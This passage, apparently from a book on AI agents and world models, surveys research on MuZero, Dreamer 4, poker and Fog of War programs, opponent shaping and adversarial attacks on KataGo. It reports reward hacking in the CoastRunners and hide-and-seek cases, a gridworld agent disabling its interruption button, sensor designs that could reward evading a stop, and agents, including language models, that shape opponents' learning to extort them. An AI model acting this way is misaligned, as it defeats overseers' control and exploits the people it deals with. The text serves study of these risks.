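A learned model can also fail in a way that exact rules cannot. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero to see what its hidden states represent. They trained it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, and compared the decoded pictures with the real ones.

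In the pictures of board games, the stones were accurate for a few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the ball could be missing from the decoded picture before the model had predicted a single step. The pictures were also less accurate for positions from early in training that the finished program no longer reached. MuZero still played well because its planning corrected many of these errors, but it played worse with very large search trees.

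Training included reducing the decoder's error, so these hidden states may hold more of the image than an ordinary MuZero's would. If the ball is missing from a decoded image, the hidden state may lack it or may contain it in a form that the decoder failed to draw.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's learned model struggles to evaluate policies it was not trained on, which limits how far planning can improve on what the program already does. The network's move probabilities partly compensate by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. Good play therefore gives an operator only weak evidence of how accurate the model's predictions would be if the program did something unusual.

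Dreamer 4, a later system, shows how closely a world model's abilities depend on its training data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it act in the real game during training. To test the world model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier model in the comparison. Dreamer 4's memory covered only 9.6 seconds. The agent that trained inside this model obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long test episodes and a diamond in 0.7%.

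When the researchers trained the model only on the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans, it made poor predictions of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock. They then added videos of the Nether and a third region to the training data, but included the players' keyboard and mouse actions only for the Overworld. On two measures of image accuracy in the new regions, the model reached 76% and 80% of the score of a model trained with actions for every region.

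A model can apply what it has learned about actions to places it has learned about only from video, but it needs video of those places. A model that fails in a region of its own game because it lacks that video is unlikely to have learned about the room where its computer stands. Adding videos of ordinary life to the training data removes that limit, and Hafner and colleagues name general web video as a future source of training data.

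Learning inside a model can also prevent harm, because a half-trained robot exploring the real world may hit someone. This protection depends on the model's accuracy, since a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. Dreamer 4's training partly guards against this by penalising the policy for moving too far from a copy of itself that imitates the recorded players.

### When an agent must have learned a model

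Training an agent without giving it a world model doesn't avoid these questions if the agent is general enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to actions. The result holds for any architecture or training method.

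The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticking door that opens on 30% of pushes and closes again afterwards. A tester who doesn't know this figure offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and succeed if the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and succeed if the door opens more than k times. The button the robot presses shows the tester which result is more likely.

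With k set to 2, the chance of at most two openings in ten is 38%, so a competent robot presses red. With k set to 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it presses green. Because the robot's choices depend on how likely the door is to open, the tester can infer from this switch that the door opens about 30% of the time, even though the robot has never reported a probability.

Richens and colleagues turn this into a limit on the error. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

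|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the goal depth, the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success. For the door, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 9.7 percentage points at a depth of 51 and 3.1 points at a depth of 501. An agent that achieves longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

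The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that every state is reachable from every other. The environment's response to an action must not change over time. The agent must accept different goals as input and act deterministically, and its failure rate must hold for every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

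Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities from them with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only in part. A further version of the theorem needs only goals with two alternative ways to succeed, which is a much smaller set.

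The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal one need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. An agent that the theorem does cover could still treat a rare event as impossible. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at a depth of 501 allows an error of about two in a thousand. An operator pressing the switch might be that rare. The theorem also does not show that the agent plans with the information, only that its policy contains it.

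A chess engine does not meet the main condition. AlphaZero has only one objective, and nobody can instruct it to lose a bishop, then promote a pawn, then force a draw, so the tester cannot begin the series of choices. Chess also fails the requirement that every state be reachable from every other, because pawns never move backwards. Starting a new game after each result would fix that, but the engine would still have only one objective.

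If someone did build a chess program that could pursue all these goals, the theorem would let us recover the transitions between chess positions. It would not show that the program knew about electricity or people, because "world" in the theorem means whatever environment the goals refer to. The result becomes important for safety when an agent pursues many goals in an environment that contains people. Richens and colleagues also see a benefit, since overseers could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans.

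### Richer games and unexpected strategies

An agent learning by trial and error has more to find in a richer environment, even if it has no explicit world model. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one of the best-known demonstrations. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored when at least one could.

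The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders began to lock the ramps in place before the search started. The seekers then found a flaw in the simulated physics that let an agent standing on a box move itself and take the box with it. They climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters. Nobody had rewarded this "box surfing" directly, but it spread because it helped seekers see hiders.

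An agent can also go wrong when the physics works as intended. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. A more accurate model of the water would not have helped, because the score rewarded the circling.

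*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), turned such problems into small tests. In the off-switch test, an agent has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stuck for the rest of the episode, which represents an interruption. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button. The reward depends on whether the agent reaches the goal and how many steps it takes, so the detour earns more reward on average, although the designers did not want the agent to take it.

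Another gridworld tests side effects. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the box, but a separate score that the agent never sees records the damage. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning programs on the whole set of gridworlds, and neither solved it satisfactorily. This is unsurprising for the box, since nothing in training penalized pushing it into the corner. The gridworlds show that an agent can disable an interruption without wide knowledge, as long as it can reach the button and is rewarded for pressing it.

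### Agents trained across many games

These older agents each learned one small environment, but by 2025 a single agent could act in many. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, follows instructions in a range of commercial 3D games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, like a human player. Much of its general knowledge comes from Gemini, the Google language model it builds on.

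DeepMind, the developer of SIMA 2, reported that the agent roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA, from 2024, and could carry out tasks in games it had not trained on, including ASKA, a Viking survival game. It also reported that SIMA 2 acted in new 3D worlds generated by another DeepMind model, Genie 3, and improved by practicing tasks that Gemini set and scored. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 still struggled with long tasks and had a short memory.

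NitroGen, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in January 2026, plays by imitating players, without searching through an explicit world model. It learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. In games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch.

Agents like SIMA 2 come much closer than a chess engine to meeting the conditions of the world-model theorem, because they accept many goals in one environment. But they struggle with long tasks, so the theorem guarantees less about the accuracy of their world models. Their outputs are also much less restricted than AlphaZero's, since a keyboard and mouse can operate almost any program on a computer. The software that connects the agent's outputs to the game window keeps it inside the game, and whoever deploys the agent can change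 that software.

### The chess robot in Moscow

Knowing more about its surroundings can also make a machine safer. In July 2022, at a tournament in Moscow, a chess-playing robot arm grabbed a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. The Guardian reported the accident that month in *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent*, drawing on Russian media and a video of the game. The video shows the arm holding the boy's finger for several seconds before adults free him.

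According to Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, the robot had just taken one of the boy's pieces, and the boy moved without waiting for it to finish. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, also said that the boy had hurried, and that the robot had appeared at many earlier events and its operators had apparently overlooked the danger. The boy reportedly finished the tournament with his finger in a cast. These accounts come from chess officials, who had an interest in how the public saw the event, not from an engineering investigation.

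Nothing in the accounts of the injury suggests that the robot meant to hurt the boy or that its chess was at fault. A chess engine can choose a good move while the arm making that move closes on a hand. Better chess would not have prevented the injury, because the board position doesn't include the player's hands. The robot needed some way to detect a hand and stop.

Engineers have standard methods for protecting people who work beside robots. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, includes monitoring where people are so that the robot keeps a safe distance, and limiting the force it can apply. Distance matters because detecting a person and stopping both take time. Suppose a child's hand moves at two metres a second, the sensor needs a tenth of a second to detect it, and a chess robot's arm needs another two tenths to stop. The hand travels 60 centimetres in that time, which is more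 than the width of a normal chessboard, so a sensor that reacts only once the hand is over the board would be too late. The arm should wait until the area around the board is clear, or move slowly and grip too weakly to break a finger.

None of this requires giving the chess engine information about people. A sensor can cut power to the arm directly to prevent an injury, while the engine still receives only the position and has nothing new to use in its plans. If the designers instead feed the sensor's readings into a learning system and count each stop as lost time, they give that system an incentive to avoid being stopped. It might learn to keep away from hands, or to move when the sensor cannot detect them.

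## Adding a model of the opponent

A sensor that tracks a player's hands does not measure how that player tends to play. Poker players hide their cards and bluff, which means betting on a weak hand in the hope that a player with a stronger one will fold. A program can bluff very well without a model of its opponent, even though bluffing seems to depend on reading the other person, because the right amount of bluffing can be calculated with arithmetic.

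### Bluffing as arithmetic

Suppose the pot, which is the money already on the table, holds 1 unit, and a player bets 1 more. The opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by also putting in 1, after which the better hand takes everything. A caller therefore risks 1 to win 2. If a share f of the bets are bluffs, and a caller always beats a bluff and loses to any other bet, calling earns on average

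2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1

This is zero when f is one third, so calling and folding do equally well. With fewer bluffs the opponent should always fold, and with more they should always call.

To see why a bettor would aim for that point, suppose the bettor holds a sure winner half the time and a sure loser the other half, and the opponent can't tell which. The bettor always bets the winners and has to decide how many losers to bet as well. These are the bettor's average winnings:

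| Losing hands that the bettor bluffs with | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium strategy here is to bluff with half the losing hands. One bet in three is then a bluff, and the strategy earns 0.75 whatever the opponent does, while the other two strategies guarantee only 0.50. A program can compute the equilibrium without any information about nerves, facial expressions or character, so its bluffs are not evidence that it has a model of human psychology.

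### Two programs that ignore who they are playing

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It computed its basic strategy by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, without any records of human games. When it searches for a better strategy during play, it first works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then acts on the one it has. This keeps its bets balanced between strong and weak hands. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents would soon learn to fold whenever it bet.

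Hidden information also complicates the search. If a program playing rock, paper, scissors assumes that its opponent will always choose each option a third of the time, playing rock every round looks as good as anything else, but the opponent could switch to paper. Pluribus's search therefore lets each player choose among four ways of continuing the hand: the basic strategy, a version that folds more often, one that calls more often, and one that raises more often. All four come from Pluribus's own strategy and don't depend on what its opponents did in earlier hands.

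Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands of poker in 12 days, against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at the game. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study the habits of Pluribus and of one another, but Pluribus did not try to study theirs. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet), with a standard error of 0.025. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against such opponents. They also say that, outside small games, existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many examples to compete with people's ability to do so.

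With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is its winnings. People can also study a fixed strategy for weaknesses. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players, but with more experience those players learned to beat the programs. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

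Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, uses the same approach as Pluribus. In this variant, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) explains that Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average. It samples a few hundred of them, builds a game tree from the sample, and computes an approximate equilibrium for that tree.

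The tree represents what the opponent can and cannot see, which is enough for Obscuro to bluff. In one game against itself, it used a bishop to capture on a square that Black was defending. Black could in fact have taken the bishop safely, but Black couldn't see White's queen, which might have been protecting it, so taking it would have meant risking a queen. Obscuro's calculation covers what any player in Black's position could know, but not the habits of a particular player.

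Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player, but Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that it may do worse against weak players than a program designed to exploit them. They describe an endgame in which Obscuro, slightly behind, sacrifices a rook for a 50% chance of capturing the king at once. This is probably the best choice against a perfect opponent, but against a weak one Obscuro could probably win without that risk by playing on patiently. As Black, it also occasionally opens with two moves that let even a beginner capture its king, if the beginner happens to attack along the right diagonal.

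Ignoring the opponent did Obscuro little harm in these tests, because it lost only three of the hundred games and won 1,000 in a row against a program that moved at random. Opponent models are more useful in games where equilibrium play gains little against bad players. Rock, paper, scissors is the extreme case, because equilibrium play only breaks even on average against any opponent.

### Inferring how an opponent plays

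To exploit an opponent, a program first has to predict what the opponent will do, usually from past actions. Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone survey the methods in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018). In one simple form of what they call policy reconstruction, the program can count how often the opponent took each action in each situation and treat the proportions as probabilities.

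Counting an opponent's moves takes many rounds to reveal a habit. If an opponent plays rock half the time, the share of rock in the first 20 rounds has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points. Half is only 17 points above the third expected from an opponent with no preference, so 20 rounds aren't enough to be confident that the opponent favours rock. After 400 rounds the standard error is 2.5 points. Counting is harder in poker because there are far more situations to count and players who fold usually don't show their cards.

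Type-based reasoning needs fewer observations because it starts with a list of possible kinds of opponent. The program gives each type a starting probability and updates it using Bayes' rule:

P(type | actions) ∝ P(type) × P(a₁ | type) × P(a₂ | type) × …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the opponent's observed actions. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be a balanced player, who chooses each option a third of the time, or a rock-lover, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent plays rock, rock, paper, rock. A rock-lover would produce this sequence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 3.1%, and a balanced player with a probability of 1.2%. After only four rounds, the program assigns a 72% probability to the opponent being a rock-lover.

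This speed depends on the list including the opponent's type. The probabilities always add up to one, so if the opponent fits none of the types, the program can still assign almost all the probability to one of them.

Tree search can use such predictions too. *CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette, 2025) traces the idea to Peter Jansen's 1992 work, which modified ordinary search to account for how the opponent searches. Later researchers gave the search several ready-made opponent models and let it infer which mixture best predicted the opponent's actions. With an opponent model, a search can favour a trap that AlphaZero's search would value at about minus one pawn. If the model predicts that this opponent will fall into the trap nine times in ten, and the trap wins five pawns' worth of material when it works and loses about one pawn when it fails, its expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1, or 4.4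 pawns. These search methods rely on extensive knowledge of the particular game, and Rautureau and Piette know of no attempt to make opponent modelling general.

A neural network can learn to describe an opponent by compressing the opponent's actions into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which the policy receives as an extra input. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) mentions LILI, a 2020 method of this kind that learns a hidden representation of the opponent's overall strategy instead of modelling its policy explicitly.

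With an embedding, programmers don't have to list the types of opponent, but they also don't choose what the numbers represent. What they represent depends on how the training opponents differed and which differences helped with prediction or play. A network trained only against other programs has no examples of tiredness or frustration to learn from. Games against people could provide examples, if those states affected the moves. An overseer can read a table of counts directly, but needs further tests to find out what an embedding contains.

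### The price of exploitation

Suppose the program has correctly identified the rock-lover, against whom paper earns 0.25 a round. If the program switches to paper in a fraction p of rounds and otherwise plays the equilibrium, it gains 0.25p per round. But if the opponent notices and plays scissors every time, the program loses p per round. At p = 1/3, it gains about 0.08 per round if the opponent keeps favoring rock and loses about 0.33 if the opponent switches to scissors.

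The possible loss is four times the possible gain, whatever p is. If the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays the best reply, exploitation is worthwhile only when 0.25w > 1 − w, or when w is above 80%.

An opponent can also mislead the model deliberately. While the program still plays the equilibrium, an opponent can favour rock for a hundred rounds without lowering their expected score, wait for the program to shift to paper, and then switch to scissors. Better statistics would not prevent this, because the program's record of those rounds is accurate.

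Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a better way to make this trade in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). To account for uncertainty about the model, they assume that the opponent must follow it with probability w and can otherwise play anything, then find an equilibrium of this altered game. The program's strategy in that equilibrium is called a restricted Nash response. It ranges from ordinary equilibrium play when w is 0 to a best response to the model when w is 1.

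Against the rock-lover, the calculation gives three strategies:

| Weight on the model (w) | Rock / paper / scissors | Gain if the model is right | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy replaces scissors, which does badly against an opponent who favors rock, with more paper. It keeps rock as protection against an opponent who switches to scissors. It has the same worst loss as the simple mixture with p = 1/3 but twice the gain. Johanson and colleagues proved the general result that no strategy with the same limit on its losses gains more against the model. Moving from the middle strategy to pure paper adds only 0.08 to the gain and triples the worst loss.

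A restricted Nash response still carries some risk, and someone has to choose w. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm asked when a program can exploit an opponent while guaranteeing the value of the game over the whole match. Their answer is that the program should risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

The program keeps a budget, which starts at zero. In each round it picks the strategy that does best against its model, among those whose worst loss is no larger than the budget. It then updates the budget:

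new budget = old budget + average result against the opponent's action − value of the game

The average is over the program's own random choices, so a lucky win adds nothing to the budget. For example, if a program plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and happens to win a round, the budget stays at zero because the opponent has made no mistake.

In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, no action loses on average to equilibrium play, so the budget never grows. This kind of exploitation is therefore impossible, and the trick with a hundred rounds of rock fails. Suppose the opponent also has a fourth option, feather, which loses to everything. An opponent who plays feather once gives the program a budget of 1, which it can use for one round of pure paper or three rounds of the rock-and-paper mixture. If the opponent answers pure paper with scissors, the budget falls to zero and the program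 returns to equilibrium play, no worse off than if it had never deviated. If the opponent plays rock, the budget rises to 2.

Poker players can make mistakes of this kind, such as folding a hand that cannot lose. Folded cards stay hidden, so a cautious program can count only what the opponent must have given away whatever the cards were. Brown and Sandholm cite this work as an exception to the rule that a program becomes exploitable when it departs from equilibrium play.

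In this research, "safe" refers only to the program's own score. A poker program can meet this definition while finding a gambler's weaknesses and steadily winning their savings. Opponent modelling creates this harm by making the program's winnings depend more on its opponent's weaknesses. It does not change the program's ability to resist its operators, since the program's outputs are still moves in the game.

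### Influencing what an opponent learns

The methods described so far predict what an opponent will do. If the opponent is learning, the program's moves also affect what the opponent does later. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, a 2023 paper, defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning and the behaviour that follows from it.

The usual test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Lu and colleagues use, the payoffs are:

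| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| You defect | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two players who both cooperate are better off than two who both defect, but in any single round each does better by defecting. Naive learners, which are programs that treat each other as fixed parts of the environment, usually end up always defecting.

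Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that takes the other player's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two strategies, and let V₁ be the first player's expected payoff. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, a small change in whatever direction raises the opponent's own payoff. That direction depends on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can steer the opponent by changing its own strategy.

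A simple family of strategies illustrates the steering. The program always defects after its opponent defects, and cooperates with probability x after its opponent cooperates. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 point but gains an average of 2x in the next round. Cooperating therefore raises its total score if x is above one half, and a learner that discovers this will cooperate more. If x is 1, the program is playing tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move, and two cooperating players average −1 each. If x is 0.6, an opponent who always cooperates averages −1.8, which is still better than the −2 from mutual defection, while the program averages −0.6. This second arrangement is a form of extortion, because the opponent does best by cooperating but the program takes most of the benefit.

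In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners settled on mutual defection and averaged about −2 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners developed tit-for-tat and cooperated, although each pursued only its own payoff. The basic method needs access to the opponent's parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also built a version that infers them from behaviour. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes its opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA learner expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping.

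Lu and colleagues removed these restrictions with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which treats a series of games as one larger game. In each step of the larger game, M-FOS chooses a strategy, plays an episode of the prisoner's dilemma with it, and collects the payoff. The opponent then learns from the episode before the next step. Training rewards M-FOS for its total payoff over 100 such steps, so a strategy that loses a little early on can still increase the total if it changes what the opponent learns.

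M-FOS learned to exploit or to cooperate depending on its training partners. It averaged −0.51 against naive learners and −0.73 against LOLA, both better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. The simple extortion strategy above can get at most just under −0.5, when x is barely over one half. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 paper, reports that once the learner cooperates consistently, M-FOS alternates between extortion and outright defection. When M-FOS trained against copies of itself, after an early phase against naive learners, it averaged −1.01, which is almost full cooperation.

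M-FOS did this without a model of how its opponent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma it could see the opponent's current strategy, but it discovered by trial and error how that strategy would change. It learned this from the training signal, as did the tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents. Training can reward manipulation that nobody has programmed when a learner's score includes the opponent's later behaviour, because the learner then gets credit for changing how its opponent plays. A score that covers only the current game gives no such credit.

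### Shaping between language models

Language models can shape each other in the same way, at least in very small games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, to play repeated games by outputting a single token such as "C" or "D". One copy was a naive learner, which updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, to increase its total score across all five. The shaper's prompt included a running count of the outcomes.

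In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection, each earning 1 per round. When one player was a shaper, it earned 3.96 per round and its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew almost all its cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from the extra information alone.

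The opponent finished worse off than if it had defected. Tit-for-tat and standard extortion can't achieve this, because they leave the other player a reason to cooperate. This probably happened because the opponent had almost stopped trying anything but cooperation by the time the shaper stopped cooperating, so it rarely discovered that defecting would score higher. If so, the result partly reflects a weakness in how this opponent learned, and a learner that kept exploring might avoid being exploited.

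Shaping also helped both players in some games. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but either can hunt a hare alone for a smaller, certain reward. Pairs of naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30, while a shaper and a naive learner reliably hunted stags and averaged 3.96 each. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it gained most from mutual cooperation. Its opponent's average reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86, although the opponent's reward for each outcome stayed the same.

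These experiments used one small model and games with two choices, and the players could not talk to each other. They also depended on an opponent that kept training on the games it played. A language model with fixed weights has no updates for a shaper to steer, although it can still respond to its prompt. Garcia Segura and colleagues expect the risk to matter most for models that keep learning from their interactions, because another agent could influence that learning without access to their weights.

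## Attacks that use a model of another program

A program that infers its opponent's habits from past games may get them wrong. An attacker with a copy of the opposing program can instead run the copy on any position to see what it would play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this kind of access to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. Some of their tests varied only the attacker's model of KataGo, so the results come close to measuring how much an accurate opponent model helps.

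### Training against a fixed victim

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays about as well as a top-100 European player when it doesn't search, and better than any person when it uses more than about 128 search visits per move.

The attacker has the same basic design as KataGo but a much smaller network, which starts with random weights. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim, and trains only on its own turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read the weights, and it can act only by placing a stone or passing.

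A random network would lose almost every game against the finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained the attacker against earlier versions, which KataGo's developers had published. They moved to a later version whenever the attacker was winning often enough. In the longest run, they then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Approximate Exploitability*. They explain that when the victim is fixed, only the attacker learns, and the victim's replies are part of the environment, like the rules. The best strategy in that environment is a best response to the victim, though a real training run finds only an approximation.

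### What the attacker's search assumes

The attacker's search can't use one network for both sides, as AlphaZero's does, because the attacker has learned to play very differently from KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the search chooses the victim's replies, and compared two main versions:

- Sampling draws each reply at random from the probabilities that the victim's network outputs. This is an almost exact model of a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches.
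- Full simulation runs a new search with the victim's network for every reply. This models a searching victim accurately, but it multiplies the attacker's computation by the victim's number of visits.

Suppose a move wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim finds the one reply that refutes it. The victim's network gives that reply a probability of 2%, but with search the victim finds it 95% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the move's value depends on the model:

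| How the attacker's search predicts the reply | Chance of the refutation | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply the search can find | Close to 100% | About −1 |
| Sampling from the victim's network | 2% | 0.96 |
| Full simulation of the searching victim | 95% | −0.90 |

Sampling correctly models a victim that doesn't search, so the attacker plays a winning trap that an ordinary search would reject. If the victim does search, sampling still gives the same 0.96, so the attacker plays the trap and the victim refutes it.

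### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, a player generally gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The first attacker secured one corner and left stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, far ahead by human judgment, passed without removing them. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo scored almost nothing for its huge territory.

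This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The attack was also the clearest test of the opponent model. Using sampling and 200 visits per move, the attacker won all 160 games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo eight visits per move, so the sampling model no longer matched its play, and the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. The same attacker won 88% of games when they switched it to full simulation. The extra computation in full simulation is unlikely to explain the difference, because giving the sampling version a larger search didn't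 help.

When the victim used 16 visits, however, the attacker won only 8% of games, even with full simulation. It had trained only against victims without search and had learned one trick. Even when it could predict perfectly that the victim would avoid that trick, it had no other to try.

### The ring of stones

Wang and colleagues blocked the pass attack with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. The researchers then repeated the training against the defended version, and the new attacker found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones.

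In Go, stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker starts by building a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it or connecting the ring to other stones. Instead it plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the ring, which is often large enough to decide the game.

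According to the team's Go expert, even someone with only a few months' experience might find the saving move. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at 99%, and it often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture. In some positions, recolouring a single stone so that the ring no longer closes changes the network's evaluation dramatically, although it hardly affects the actual state of the game.

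The ring attacker won 95.7% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Against the undefended version, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so their margin of error is roughly plus or minus 12 percentage points. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

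The accuracy of the model mattered much less here. The attacker used sampling, so it modeled a KataGo that searched ten million positions as one that didn't search at all. This crude model was enough because search rarely corrected KataGo's misjudgment in time. Fully simulating KataGo's search brought no improvement in tests with up to 128 victim visits.

A better model of the victim would still help the attacker in some of the games it loses. Wang and colleagues found five games against a million-visit victim in which the attacker had trapped a ring and then let it escape. With sampling, the attacker chose the losing move in all five. Simulating 10 visits of the victim's search corrected two of these moves, and simulating 100,000 corrected all five. A partial simulation also takes far less computation than a full one. For an attacker that makes 600 visits, simulating 100 victim visits adds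 about 60,000 visits per move, compared with 600 million for a full simulation.

Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. They estimate that the replica's strength at 800 visits is between that of a top-300 player and slightly above that of the world's best. If each player takes each colour equally often, the value of the match is zero, so a 65% win rate implies an exploitability of at least about 0.30, on a scale where 1 means losing every game. The defended KataGo's result at 4,096 visits implies an exploitability of at least 0.91.

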